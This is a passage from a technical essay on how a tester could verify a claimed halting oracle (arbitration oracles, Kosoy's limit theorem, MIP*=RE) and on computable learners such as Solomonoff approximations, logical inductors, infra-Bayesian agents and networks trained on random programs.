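If a tester calculates a deadline in advance and rejects any number that has not ended by then, the tester will sometimes reject a genuine oracle. This follows from a theorem by Leitsch and colleagues that no program can calculate, for every halting program, a limit on the length of the shortest proof that it halts. With such a limit, one could check every proof up to that length and solve the halting problem. A calculable limit on the number of digits in the halting time would also solve it, because a number with $d$ digits is less than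 $10^d$ and one could run the program for that many steps.

In practice, even a genuine oracle would miss any deadline for writing out the running times of some very small machines. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that the running time of the longest-running six-state machine found so far is physically impossible to write out in standard notation. A tester who asked for the digits of that number could not tell an honest box from a dishonest one, because both would keep producing digits without finishing.

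Taylor accepted the objection and added a note that the first result assumes the box returns an ordinary whole number. But one participant in a related discussion pointed out that no nonstandard model of PA is computable, so a sceptic who suspects the box follows such a model has already conceded that it does something no Turing machine can.

### Devices that answer only with bits

Taylor's second result concerns boxes that return a single bit. Consider Turing machines that print either 0 or 1 if they halt. An arbitration oracle O takes any such machine N and returns

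$$O(N)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } N \text{ prints } 0,\\ 1 & \text{if } N \text{ prints } 1,\\ 0 \text{ or } 1 & \text{if } N \text{ never halts.}\end{cases}$$

If N never halts, either answer is right. The box's answer can be wrong only if N halts, so running N exposes any mistake in finitely many steps. Each answer is at most one bit long.

No program can compute an arbitration oracle O. If one could, we could write a machine N that calculates O(N) and prints the opposite bit, since a standard technique lets a program refer to its own code. N always halts because O always gives an answer, so O(N) must be the bit that N prints. But N prints 1 − O(N), which is a contradiction.

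A halting oracle can do everything an arbitration oracle does, since one can ask whether N halts and, if it does, run it. But some arbitration oracles are too weak to solve the halting problem. Taylor took the idea from reflective oracles, which have a similar freedom when a program never prints anything. Scott Aaronson had earlier studied the same task as the consistent guessing problem.

The proof also gives a way to expose a computable mimic. A tester who has the mimic's source code can write a machine that runs this code on the machine's own description and prints the opposite of the result. One question about that machine is enough to expose the mimic. If the box is sealed, the tester can write such a machine for every possible source code in turn, ask about each, and run them all in parallel. Any mimic that always answers will eventually be asked about the machine built from its own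 code. But if that code is 100 bits long, the tester may have to ask about 2¹⁰⁰ questions first, which would take about 10²⁶ years at one an hour. After asking the right question, the tester must still wait for an ordinary computer to repeat the mimic's calculation.

Taylor argued that an arbitration oracle is also the most that such tests can detect, because anyone who had one could use it to imitate a stronger device. Suppose the stronger device is a halting oracle. The imitator starts with the axioms of PA and adds the axiom "box B is a halting oracle". It then goes through every statement in the language of this theory, one by one:

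- For each statement, it writes a machine that searches for proofs, prints 1 if it proves the statement, prints 0 if it refutes it, and otherwise runs for ever.
- It asks the arbitration oracle about this machine and adds the statement to the axioms after a 1, or its negation after a 0.

This never produces a contradiction if the axioms were consistent to begin with. The arbitration oracle has to return 1 for a statement that the axioms prove and 0 for one that they refute, and if they do neither, both answers are consistent with them. The list eventually reaches the statement "B says that program 17 halts", and after that the imitator has an answer to give if someone asks about program 17.

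All its answers are consistent with PA and with B being a halting oracle, so a tester who reasons in PA will never refute it. Yet some of its answers may be false. For example, it may say that a program searching for a contradiction in PA halts. The same method can imitate any device that PA can describe without contradiction, including oracles at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

A tester who accepts ZF as well as PA can refute that answer, because ZF proves that PA is consistent. But an imitator can build its answers from ZF just as easily, and then it can safely say that Reshetnikov's 215-state machine halts.

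Taylor thought that giving the tester an arbitration oracle would not help either. The tester's device and the box can be treated as a pair, supposedly made up of an arbitration oracle and a halting oracle, and an imitator can produce consistent answers for the pair too. A commenter noticed that this lets one imitator control both devices, and asked what would happen if the tester's oracle were independent. Taylor doubted that a second arbitration oracle would help but had no proof.

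Having their own oracle could help the tester in some cases. Suppose the imitator says that a machine prints 1, although the machine never halts, and the tester's oracle happens to return 0 for it. An arbitration oracle returns 0 only if the machine does not print 1, so the imitator is wrong. But the tester can conclude this only if they are certain that their own oracle is genuine, and no finite test can establish that.

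### What a computable test can establish in the limit

A tester can grow more confident over time that the box follows a given ordinary program, instead of only trying to refute that claim. The tester compares the box with the program on one input after another, raises their confidence after each match, and drops it to zero after a mismatch. The confidence then tends to 1 if the box always matches the program and to 0 otherwise.

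A hypothesis is complete if it fixes every answer. Kosoy claims that a computable test can establish a complete hypothesis in the limit only if those answers are computable.

Let h be the endless list of yes-or-no answers that a genuine oracle would give. Suppose that a test reads a box's answers in order and assigns a confidence after each one. Suppose also that this confidence tends to 1 if the box follows h forever and to 0 if it ever departs from h. If the box follows h, then the confidence stays above one half after some point N. If the box gives any other list, the confidence falls to one half or below at some point after N.

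A program can now compute h without an oracle. To find the kth answer, it checks all possible lists of answers, of increasing length, and strikes out each list on which the test's confidence falls to one half or below after point N. It never strikes out a list that matches h. Because each answer has only two possible values, there is some finite length at which it has struck out every list with the wrong kth answer, so all the remaining lists give the right one. Therefore h is computable and cannot be a halting oracle's list, which is uncomputable.

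The proof fails if each answer can be any whole number, because there are then infinitely many lists of each length to strike out. The proof therefore does not conflict with Taylor's result about boxes that return halting times.

It does not conflict with the result about arbitration oracles either, because "this box is an arbitration oracle" is an incomplete hypothesis. It fixes the answers only for machines that halt, so infinitely many boxes satisfy it. Kosoy gives a similar example, "this box is a halting oracle in some model of PA", and accepts that a tester could become sure of such a hypothesis in the limit. That would amount to knowing that the box is a hypercomputer without knowing which one.

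Kosoy adds that the tester's confidence would grow extremely slowly, and that fairly simple computable rivals would remain plausible for an uncomputably long time. Although no program can produce the box's answers, the procedure for testing the hypothesis is a computable description of it. Kosoy therefore thinks a reasoner can learn such a fact without uncomputable hypotheses, as long as it has hypotheses that describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

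Someone in the same discussion replied that certainty is out of reach even for ordinary software. We could never test a function that compares two whole numbers on every pair that would fit in a computer's memory, so we can't be sure that it won't one day return something absurd. Kosoy answered that the two cases differ in principle, because some series of tests would bring our confidence in working ordinary software as close to 1 as we liked, but no series would do so for a halting oracle.

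### Two entangled players

Tests that use unpredictable questions can show more than tests that only check a finished answer. Leitsch and colleagues give an example in which a box reports that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The tester secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the box which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful enough box can always answer correctly. If they are the same, it can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. A long run of correct answers therefore convinces the tester that the networks are different, even though the tester hasn't solved the problem.

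With a single box, exchanges of this kind let a polynomial-time tester verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Two boxes that cannot communicate let the tester verify more, because the tester can check their answers against each other.

Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP\*=RE* that if the two boxes also share entangled quantum particles, they can convince the tester that a program halts. Entanglement lets separated boxes coordinate their answers in ways that no plan agreed in advance could. MIP\* is the class of problems that a polynomial-time tester can verify by questioning such boxes. RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can eventually confirm, and the halting problem is the hardest of them.

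For each program p, the tester constructs a game $G_p$. The tester sends one question to each player, receives one answer from each and decides whether they have won. Let $\text{val}^*(G_p)$ be the highest probability of winning that entangled players can achieve. Then

$$\text{val}^*(G_p)=1\ \text{ if } p \text{ halts},\qquad \text{val}^*(G_p)\le \tfrac12\ \text{ if } p \text{ never halts}.$$

If p never halts, the players' chance of winning 20 rounds in a row is at most one in a million. The tester's time per round depends on the length of p, not on how long p runs. The tester never learns the halting time, which might have too many digits to write down. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) describes this as certifying a computation of unlimited duration with a time-limited experiment in two laboratories.

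The proof's central idea is a game that contains larger copies of itself. In version n of the game, the tester runs p for n steps and lets the players win if it halts. Otherwise the tester plays a compressed form of version $2^n$. The tester has no time to write out that version's long questions, so the players generate them, and tests of the players' entanglement keep them from cheating. If p halts, the chain eventually reaches a version that runs p long enough for it to halt. *The Aldous--Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) shows that a more restricted type of game is enough.

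The players do not have to be hypercomputers. If p halts, they can learn this by running it and then find a winning strategy by a finite search. Their success therefore shows that p halts, but it does not show that they have an oracle.

The players can convince a tester that a machine halts, but no such game exists for "never halts", so *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) goes too far in saying that they can convince a tester "whether or not" a machine halts. If a game for "never halts" existed, a program could search through ever-larger strategies until it found a winning one, and so recognize every program that never halts. Running the program in question alongside that search would then solve the halting problem. A tester can still combine the game with Taylor's approach by demanding the game whenever the box answers "halts" and running the program whenever it answers "never halts".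 The tester would then eventually detect every wrong answer, with as little doubt as they liked.

This is consistent with Kosoy's theorem, even though the players' answers are short and the tester uses only an ordinary computer. The theorem allows for boxes that behave in any way at all, whereas the limit of one half applies only to players who obey certain physical laws. The test therefore depends on several assumptions about physics.

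The players must be unable to communicate, so the tester could put them in distant laboratories and demand answers before light could travel between them. If signals could travel faster than light, the players could agree on their answers and the game would prove nothing.

Quantum theory must also hold for entangled systems of any size. No computable function of p's length bounds the entanglement the players need. If one did, a program could decide whether p halts by trying every strategy within the bound. For some short programs that halt, honest players would therefore need more entangled particles than the observable universe could supply. Small imperfections matter less, because winning 90 per cent of a thousand rounds is still clear evidence of a win rate above one half.

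The last assumption concerns how quantum theory describes two separate laboratories. The usual description gives each laboratory its own space of possible states. A more general one requires only that the order of the laboratories' measurements has no effect. Boris Tsirelson asked whether the two descriptions allow the same correlations, and the theorem of Ji and colleagues implies that they do not.

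Under the liberal description, an algorithm can calculate upper bounds on the players' chance of winning that converge to the true value. If that value were below 1 for every program that never halts, the bounds would eventually fall below 1 for each of these programs, which would solve the halting problem. So for some programs that never halt, players under the liberal description could win every round.

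Reshetnikov's 215-state machine is an example, if ZF is consistent. Calculating a limit below 1 for its game would amount to proving in ZF that the machine never halts, and ZF has no such proof. If the world supplied players of this kind, they could convince the tester that the machine halts, as could a box that follows a nonstandard model. A tester who uses the theorem therefore has to trust a physical theory instead of the box.

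### Trusting a theory instead of a test

Chow, Toby Ord and others argued in 2004 about whether such trust is enough. Chow proposed the "Finite Verification Thesis", that computations we can verify physically with finite resources have a certainty that other computations cannot have. Ord, a philosopher who has written on hypercomputation, saw no reason to accept it. The computer scientist Piyush Kurur replied that anyone who builds a hypercomputer from a physical theory must first be confident the theory is true. If the theory predicts that some constant equals Omega, no experiment could check the whole prediction.

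Aatu Koskensilta, another participant, answered that no theory in physics meets that standard. Suppose a theory of quantum gravity becomes as well established as general relativity, and someone finds that it implies a way to build a device that decides Π₁ statements and gives a counterexample whenever one is false. Physicists test the device on statements whose truth values they know, and it is right each time. They then try it on open problems until it declares one false, and they verify its counterexample. If the theory also explained why the device works, Koskensilta thought, worrying that finitely many experiments cannot prove it would make no more sense than worrying about the same thing in quantum physics today.

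Koskensilta is right that Kurur's demand would rule out all of physics. But the counterexamples are evidence only that the device can find false statements, which an ordinary computer could also do if it searched fast enough. When the device labels a statement true, the tester has nothing to check and must rely on the theory.

How far the theory supports those answers depends on where physicists have tested it. The relativistic schemes need an observer to survive at the inner horizon of a black hole, and the analog schemes need a quantity that stays exact to unlimited precision. A theory that permits such a device may have a rival that forbids it by adding a shortest possible length or a small amount of noise, and experiments far from these extremes would support both theories equally. Koskensilta conceded that a mechanism in some remote and exotic part of the universe might be only an "ideal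 element" of the theory, a mathematical convenience that need not correspond to anything real.

The other ground for belief is that "this box is a halting oracle" is a simple hypothesis that explains all the data, so a reasoner might accept it even though no test could detect every false oracle. One participant in the discussion with Kosoy thought that if the cleverest scientists kept failing to show that the box was not an oracle, insisting that they would one day succeed would start to sound like a "God-of-the-gaps argument".

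That complaint is reasonable against someone who suspects a computable mimic, if the box has answered enough well-chosen questions and the tester knows the answers are right. It is weaker against someone who suspects an imitator with an arbitration oracle inside, because nobody who reasons in the imitator's axioms will ever detect the imitation.

Taylor considered this case too. The genuine oracle has the shorter description, so a prior that includes both hypotheses would probably give it more weight, but only by a constant factor. If the imitator took 20 more bits to describe, the odds would be about a million to one in favour of the oracle. Taylor regards this as a shift in Bayesian odds, not falsification. A reasoner whose language described the imitator in 20 fewer bits than the oracle would start with the opposite odds, and no refutation in PA would ever force the two reasoners to agree.

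## Computable and resource-bounded learners

M's predictions and AIXI's actions are uncomputable, so unless physics permits hypercomputation, any learner that people build can at best approximate them. The approximations lose some of the ideals' attractive properties and face a more ordinary form of the problem of uncomputable worlds.

### Approximations that need not agree

Critics of Solomonoff induction make two standard objections. The first is that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that the choice matters less and less as data accumulate. Any two versions of M dominate each other, so by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, each version (once normalized) assigns probability one to their predictions converging. The second objection is that nobody can compute M. Defenders reply that people can use computable approximations, for instance by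 stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that nobody can consistently give both replies. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may give zero to different sequences. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another gives zero, the first also gives positive probability to the two priors polarizing, meaning that the same evidence drives them towards complete disagreement.

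For example, suppose a "coin" predictor treats every bit as a fair flip. A "mixed" predictor gives half its weight to that hypothesis and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After ten zeros, the mixed predictor gives another zero a probability of 99.95 per cent, and the coin predictor still gives it 50 per cent. The mixed predictor also gives a probability of 99.9 per cent to all the remaining bits being zeros, while the coin predictor always gives this a probability of zero, and both gaps grow with each further zero.

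Neth claims only that convergence is not guaranteed. One could guarantee it by accepting only approximations that rule out the same things, but these would all miss some of the same computable patterns, and M is appealing because it misses none. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M under a suitable choice of universal machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate M does not exclude any computable predictor.

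A defender could keep M as the true prior and use the approximations only to estimate it. Neth doubts this is possible, because it is plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. This objection depends on physics, since an agent with a halting oracle could calculate M's predictions and escape the dilemma.

### Why powerful predictors are complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2018) measures how much a computable predictor can learn, counting a sequence as learned if the predictor gets every bit right from some point on. In Putnam's argument, a program defeats a predictor by printing the opposite of each prediction. That program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor, so a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must be at least about n bits long, even with unlimited time, memory and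 data.

Predictors of nearly that length exist. One stores the number h of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough output to include that bit. It then picks one whose output matches the data so far and predicts the bit that program printed next. This resembles the mimic that reproduces a halting box's answers from a count of halting programs. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

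Legg also proves that, in any consistent formal system, there is a value of n beyond which nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this ability. If such proofs existed for very large n, a short program could find one and print the predictor it described. The predictor would then have a short description, contradicting the first result. Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

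Only sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute are hard to learn. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program outputs the nth bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. After seeing n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and predicts the next bit from the first one whose output matches the bits seen so far. Any faster-growing computable limit would work in place of $2^n$.

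Legg excludes the halting list because no computable predictor can learn it. If a computable predictor made only finitely many mistakes on the list, adding a table of corrections would give a program that computes the list, and no such program exists.

### An oracle or a very fast computer

The difference between uncomputable sequences and ones that are extremely slow to compute matters less to a learner with a finite life. Suppose a learner can perform 10¹⁸ operations per second for a century, about 3 × 10²⁷ in total. If a box runs each program for 10²⁸ steps before reporting "never halts", it will be wrong about some programs, but the learner could never discover this by running them.

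The learner might still prove that some program halts after more than 10²⁸ steps, so the box could also check every proof short enough for the learner to write out in a lifetime. This takes exponentially more computing power than the learner has, but it is still an ordinary computation. The box and a genuine halting oracle might disagree about some programs, and the learner would never find out which was right.

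A bounded learner also faces processes that it cannot calculate even if physics is entirely computable. For example, a cipher might expand a secret 256-bit key into an endless stream of bits, with no faster way to break it than trying every key. The program that generates the stream is short, so M's total log loss is at most 256 bits plus a constant. A learner that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all. Until it found the key, it could do no better than treat the stream as coin flips, with a log loss of about one bit for each bit of the stream. M has a similar loss on the binary digits of Omega, which it cannot calculate.

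A bounded learner's world also contains computers as large as the learner, and often larger ones, so the learner cannot assume that one of its hypotheses describes the world completely. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are two attempts to reason well without that assumption.

### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "program 17 halts", and revises them forever. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and $P_n(\varphi)$ is the price of a share in $\varphi$ on day $n$. Meanwhile, a separate program, the deductive process, publishes more and more theorems of a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA).

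Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a strategy whose orders for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every "plausible world", meaning every way of labelling statements true or false that obeys the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, over all days and plausible worlds, stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

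If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem was proved, the trader would make 50 cents on each share, so its profits would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, an algorithm can compute prices that prevent all such exploitation.

The plausible worlds matter for statements that nobody can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only after a proof, their prices would measure how likely a statement was to be provable, not true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader who could keep buying at those prices would exploit the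 market even if neither statement were ever settled.

A logical inductor learns many patterns long before it could check them. If it has no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, it comes to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to each one being a 7. If an efficient method generates programs that all halt, the inductor learns to expect them to halt, often well before it could run them to the end. If the programs never halt, it at least learns not to expect them to halt even within a very long time.

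### What a logical inductor can believe about a box

The price of each statement converges, and the limits, written $P_\infty$, also define a universal predictor. Let $b_1, b_2, b_3$ and so on be new symbols that the theory says nothing about, which can stand for the successive answers of a box. For a string of answers x, let $P_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the statement that the answers begin with x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some constant C > 0,

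$$P_\infty(x) \ge C\cdot M(x)\quad\text{for every } x,$$

whereas no constant makes M dominate $P_\infty$. In the limit, a logical inductor therefore strictly dominates the universal prior.

The strictness comes from a theorem that if a program can list some axioms, and they are consistent with the theory, $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to all of them being true together. Otherwise the price of "the first n axioms are all true" would fall towards zero as n grew. A trader with one dollar could then buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on without ever running out of money. Each share is worth $1 in a world where all the axioms hold, and the deductive process never rules out such a world. The trader would be risking one dollar for an unlimited possible gain, which the definition of a logical inductor forbids.

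A program can run every Turing machine in parallel and, whenever machine i prints 0 or 1, add the axiom that $b_i$ equals that output. Together, these axioms state that the box is an arbitration oracle, which may give either answer about a machine that never halts. $P_\infty$ gives this possibility positive probability, even though every sequence of answers that satisfies the axioms is uncomputable.

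M gives arbitration oracles a total probability of zero. Suppose it gave them 10 per cent. For some k, the sequences that can be the first k answers of such an oracle have a combined probability of at most 12 per cent. To find an acceptable answer about machine i, a program could approximate M from below until it had found a probability of 8 per cent on continuations of those sequences that include the ith answer. It would then choose the answer with the larger share, which is at least 4 per cent. If that answer were wrong, at most 12 − 4 = 8 per cent would be left for genuine arbitration oracles, which contradicts the assumption that they have 10. The program would therefore always be right, but this is impossible, because no program can compute an arbitration oracle.

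The same theorem applies to a halting box. A program can list the axioms "$b_i$ is 1 exactly if program i halts" for every i, and they are consistent with PA. So a logical inductor over PA gives positive probability to the hypothesis that the aliens' box is a halting oracle, as far as the language of arithmetic can express it. But PA does not settle whether some programs halt, so these axioms also allow a box whose answers match a nonstandard model. The hypothesis is therefore "this box is a halting oracle in some model of PA", which is Kosoy's example of a hypothesis that a tester could become sure of in the limit.

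The theorem does not give positive probability to the true halting list alone, or to any other single uncomputable sequence. If a program could list axioms that fixed every bit of such a sequence, the sequence would be computable.

The original definition also does not allow for a real box, because the deductive process must be computable and so cannot publish an uncomputable device's answers. One can amend the definition by letting the process publish each answer when it arrives and giving traders access to what it has published.

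Putnam's argument also applies to logical inductors. Only the limits of their prices dominate M, and the prices on any given day are computable. Sterkenburg makes the general point that someone who uses a limit-computable predictor must decide when to stop refining an estimate and act on it. If they decide by a computable rule, the resulting predictor is no longer universal.

A logical inductor's guarantees are weak for a learner with a finite life. Setting all its prices to zero on day 23 would not disqualify it, because the definition constrains only long-run behaviour. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how fast it converges and does not make decisions.

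### Incomplete hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy has developed with Alexander Appel since 2020, is a theory of both beliefs and decisions. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it need not predict everything. A complete hypothesis is a set with only one member. For example, "every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it" is the set of all distributions with that property, whatever they imply about the odd-numbered bits. A short description can therefore cover worlds whose other features are uncomputable.

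A set of distributions does not determine a single expected reward, so the agent uses the lowest one in the set. If the hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \dots$ have weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the agent chooses the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i \min_{\mu\in H_i} \mathbf{E}_{\mu,\pi}[R],$$

where R is the total reward. For complete hypotheses, this is ordinary expected-reward maximization.

Suppose the agent bets each round on whether some program halts. A house with its own halting oracle pays $1 for a correct bet, and the agent can consult the aliens' box for 20 cents. One hypothesis is that the box is always right, which leaves open which programs halt. The other is that anything may happen. The lowest expected earnings per round are as follows.

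| Policy | The box is always right | Anything may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and follow the box | 80 cents | −20 cents |
| Bet by flipping a coin | 50 cents | 50 cents |

The coin guarantees 50 cents as long as nothing in the world can predict the flips. In a single round, the agent should pay only if the first hypothesis has a weight above 70 per cent.

In a longer game, the agent can follow the box until its first mistake and flip coins from then on. Compared with flipping coins throughout, this earns 30 cents more per round if the box is always right. If anything may happen, the worst case is a mistake in the first round, which costs the agent 70 cents. With a weight w on the first hypothesis and H rounds to play, following the box is better if

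$$30\,H\,w > 70\,(1-w).$$

If w is one in a thousand, the game has to last more than 2,331 rounds. The agent then earns 80 cents per round from a genuine oracle without assigning a probability to whether any program halts. AIXI's copying hypothesis, by contrast, also has to predict the box's answers, even if it only treats them as coin flips.

The example works only if the house knows the right answers. Otherwise, the agent might never see any consequence of wrongly answering "never halts", and the guarantee covers only rewards the agent receives. The rule can also be too cautious. If a hypothesis allows every action to end in disaster, it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

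If the agent updated every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule alone, it might abandon a plan that it rightly judged best at the start. Kosoy and Appel's update rule therefore also tracks the rewards at stake in outcomes that did not occur.

Recent theorems show when agents can learn incomplete hypotheses. In 2024, Kosoy studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown set of possible distributions over outcomes. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy gave an algorithm with a bound on how far its rewards fall short of the best guaranteed amount. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of decision problems. Their upper and lower bounds differ but are close enough to determine which classes an agent can learn at a rate given by a power of the number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy leave open how much computation the learning takes.

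Another 2025 result by Kosoy covers predictors that may name several possible answers at once, which suits a device like an arbitration oracle. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the actual answer and no answer that the true hypothesis forbids. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

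Wyeth and Hutter have connected this approach to AIXI. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts, and the missing probability is commonly interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that interpreting it as complete ignorance about what comes next is equally natural, and they study agents that value it accordingly.

### Networks trained on random programs

Researchers have also tried to approximate M by training neural networks. A network trained on sequences from many sources minimizes its log loss by predicting as a Bayesian mixture of those sources would. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore trained networks on the output of random programs, each run on a universal machine for a limited number of steps. In principle, a large enough network with enough training would approach M as the step limit rose.

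They compared several kinds of network, including transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design. Besides random programs, they used Markov sources, in which the next symbol depends on a few recent ones, and tasks based on formal grammars. They mainly measured how far a network's log loss exceeded that of the best predictor for the source. M's loss on the random programs' output can't be computed, so they used an upper bound on it based on the programs' lengths.

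Large transformers and LSTMs came close to the best possible predictions on the Markov sources, and larger networks generally did better. Training on random programs also helped networks predict other kinds of sequence. Peter Bloem confirmed in 2025 that performance on unfamiliar data improves with scale after this sort of training, and found that the trained networks later learned real-world data faster.

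Sterkenburg describes an experiment on untrained networks in which Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which function of yes-or-no inputs it computed. The probability of getting a given function was roughly $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is a measure of the function's complexity based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. This resembles M's bias towards short programs. Sterkenburg replies that every computable predictor is biased towards whatever is short in some code, so the useful question is which data suit this particular bias.

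None of these experiments tested an uncomputable source, since computer programs generated all the training sequences in Grau-Moya and colleagues' work. A trained network with fixed parameters is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. A billion parameters of 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits, and a program only slightly longer than that could run the network and print a sequence on which the network's best guess is always wrong.

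Barzdins's result about halting lists applies to the network too. More training or a larger network could improve the answers about small programs, but the total log loss on those lists would still grow in proportion to the number of questions.
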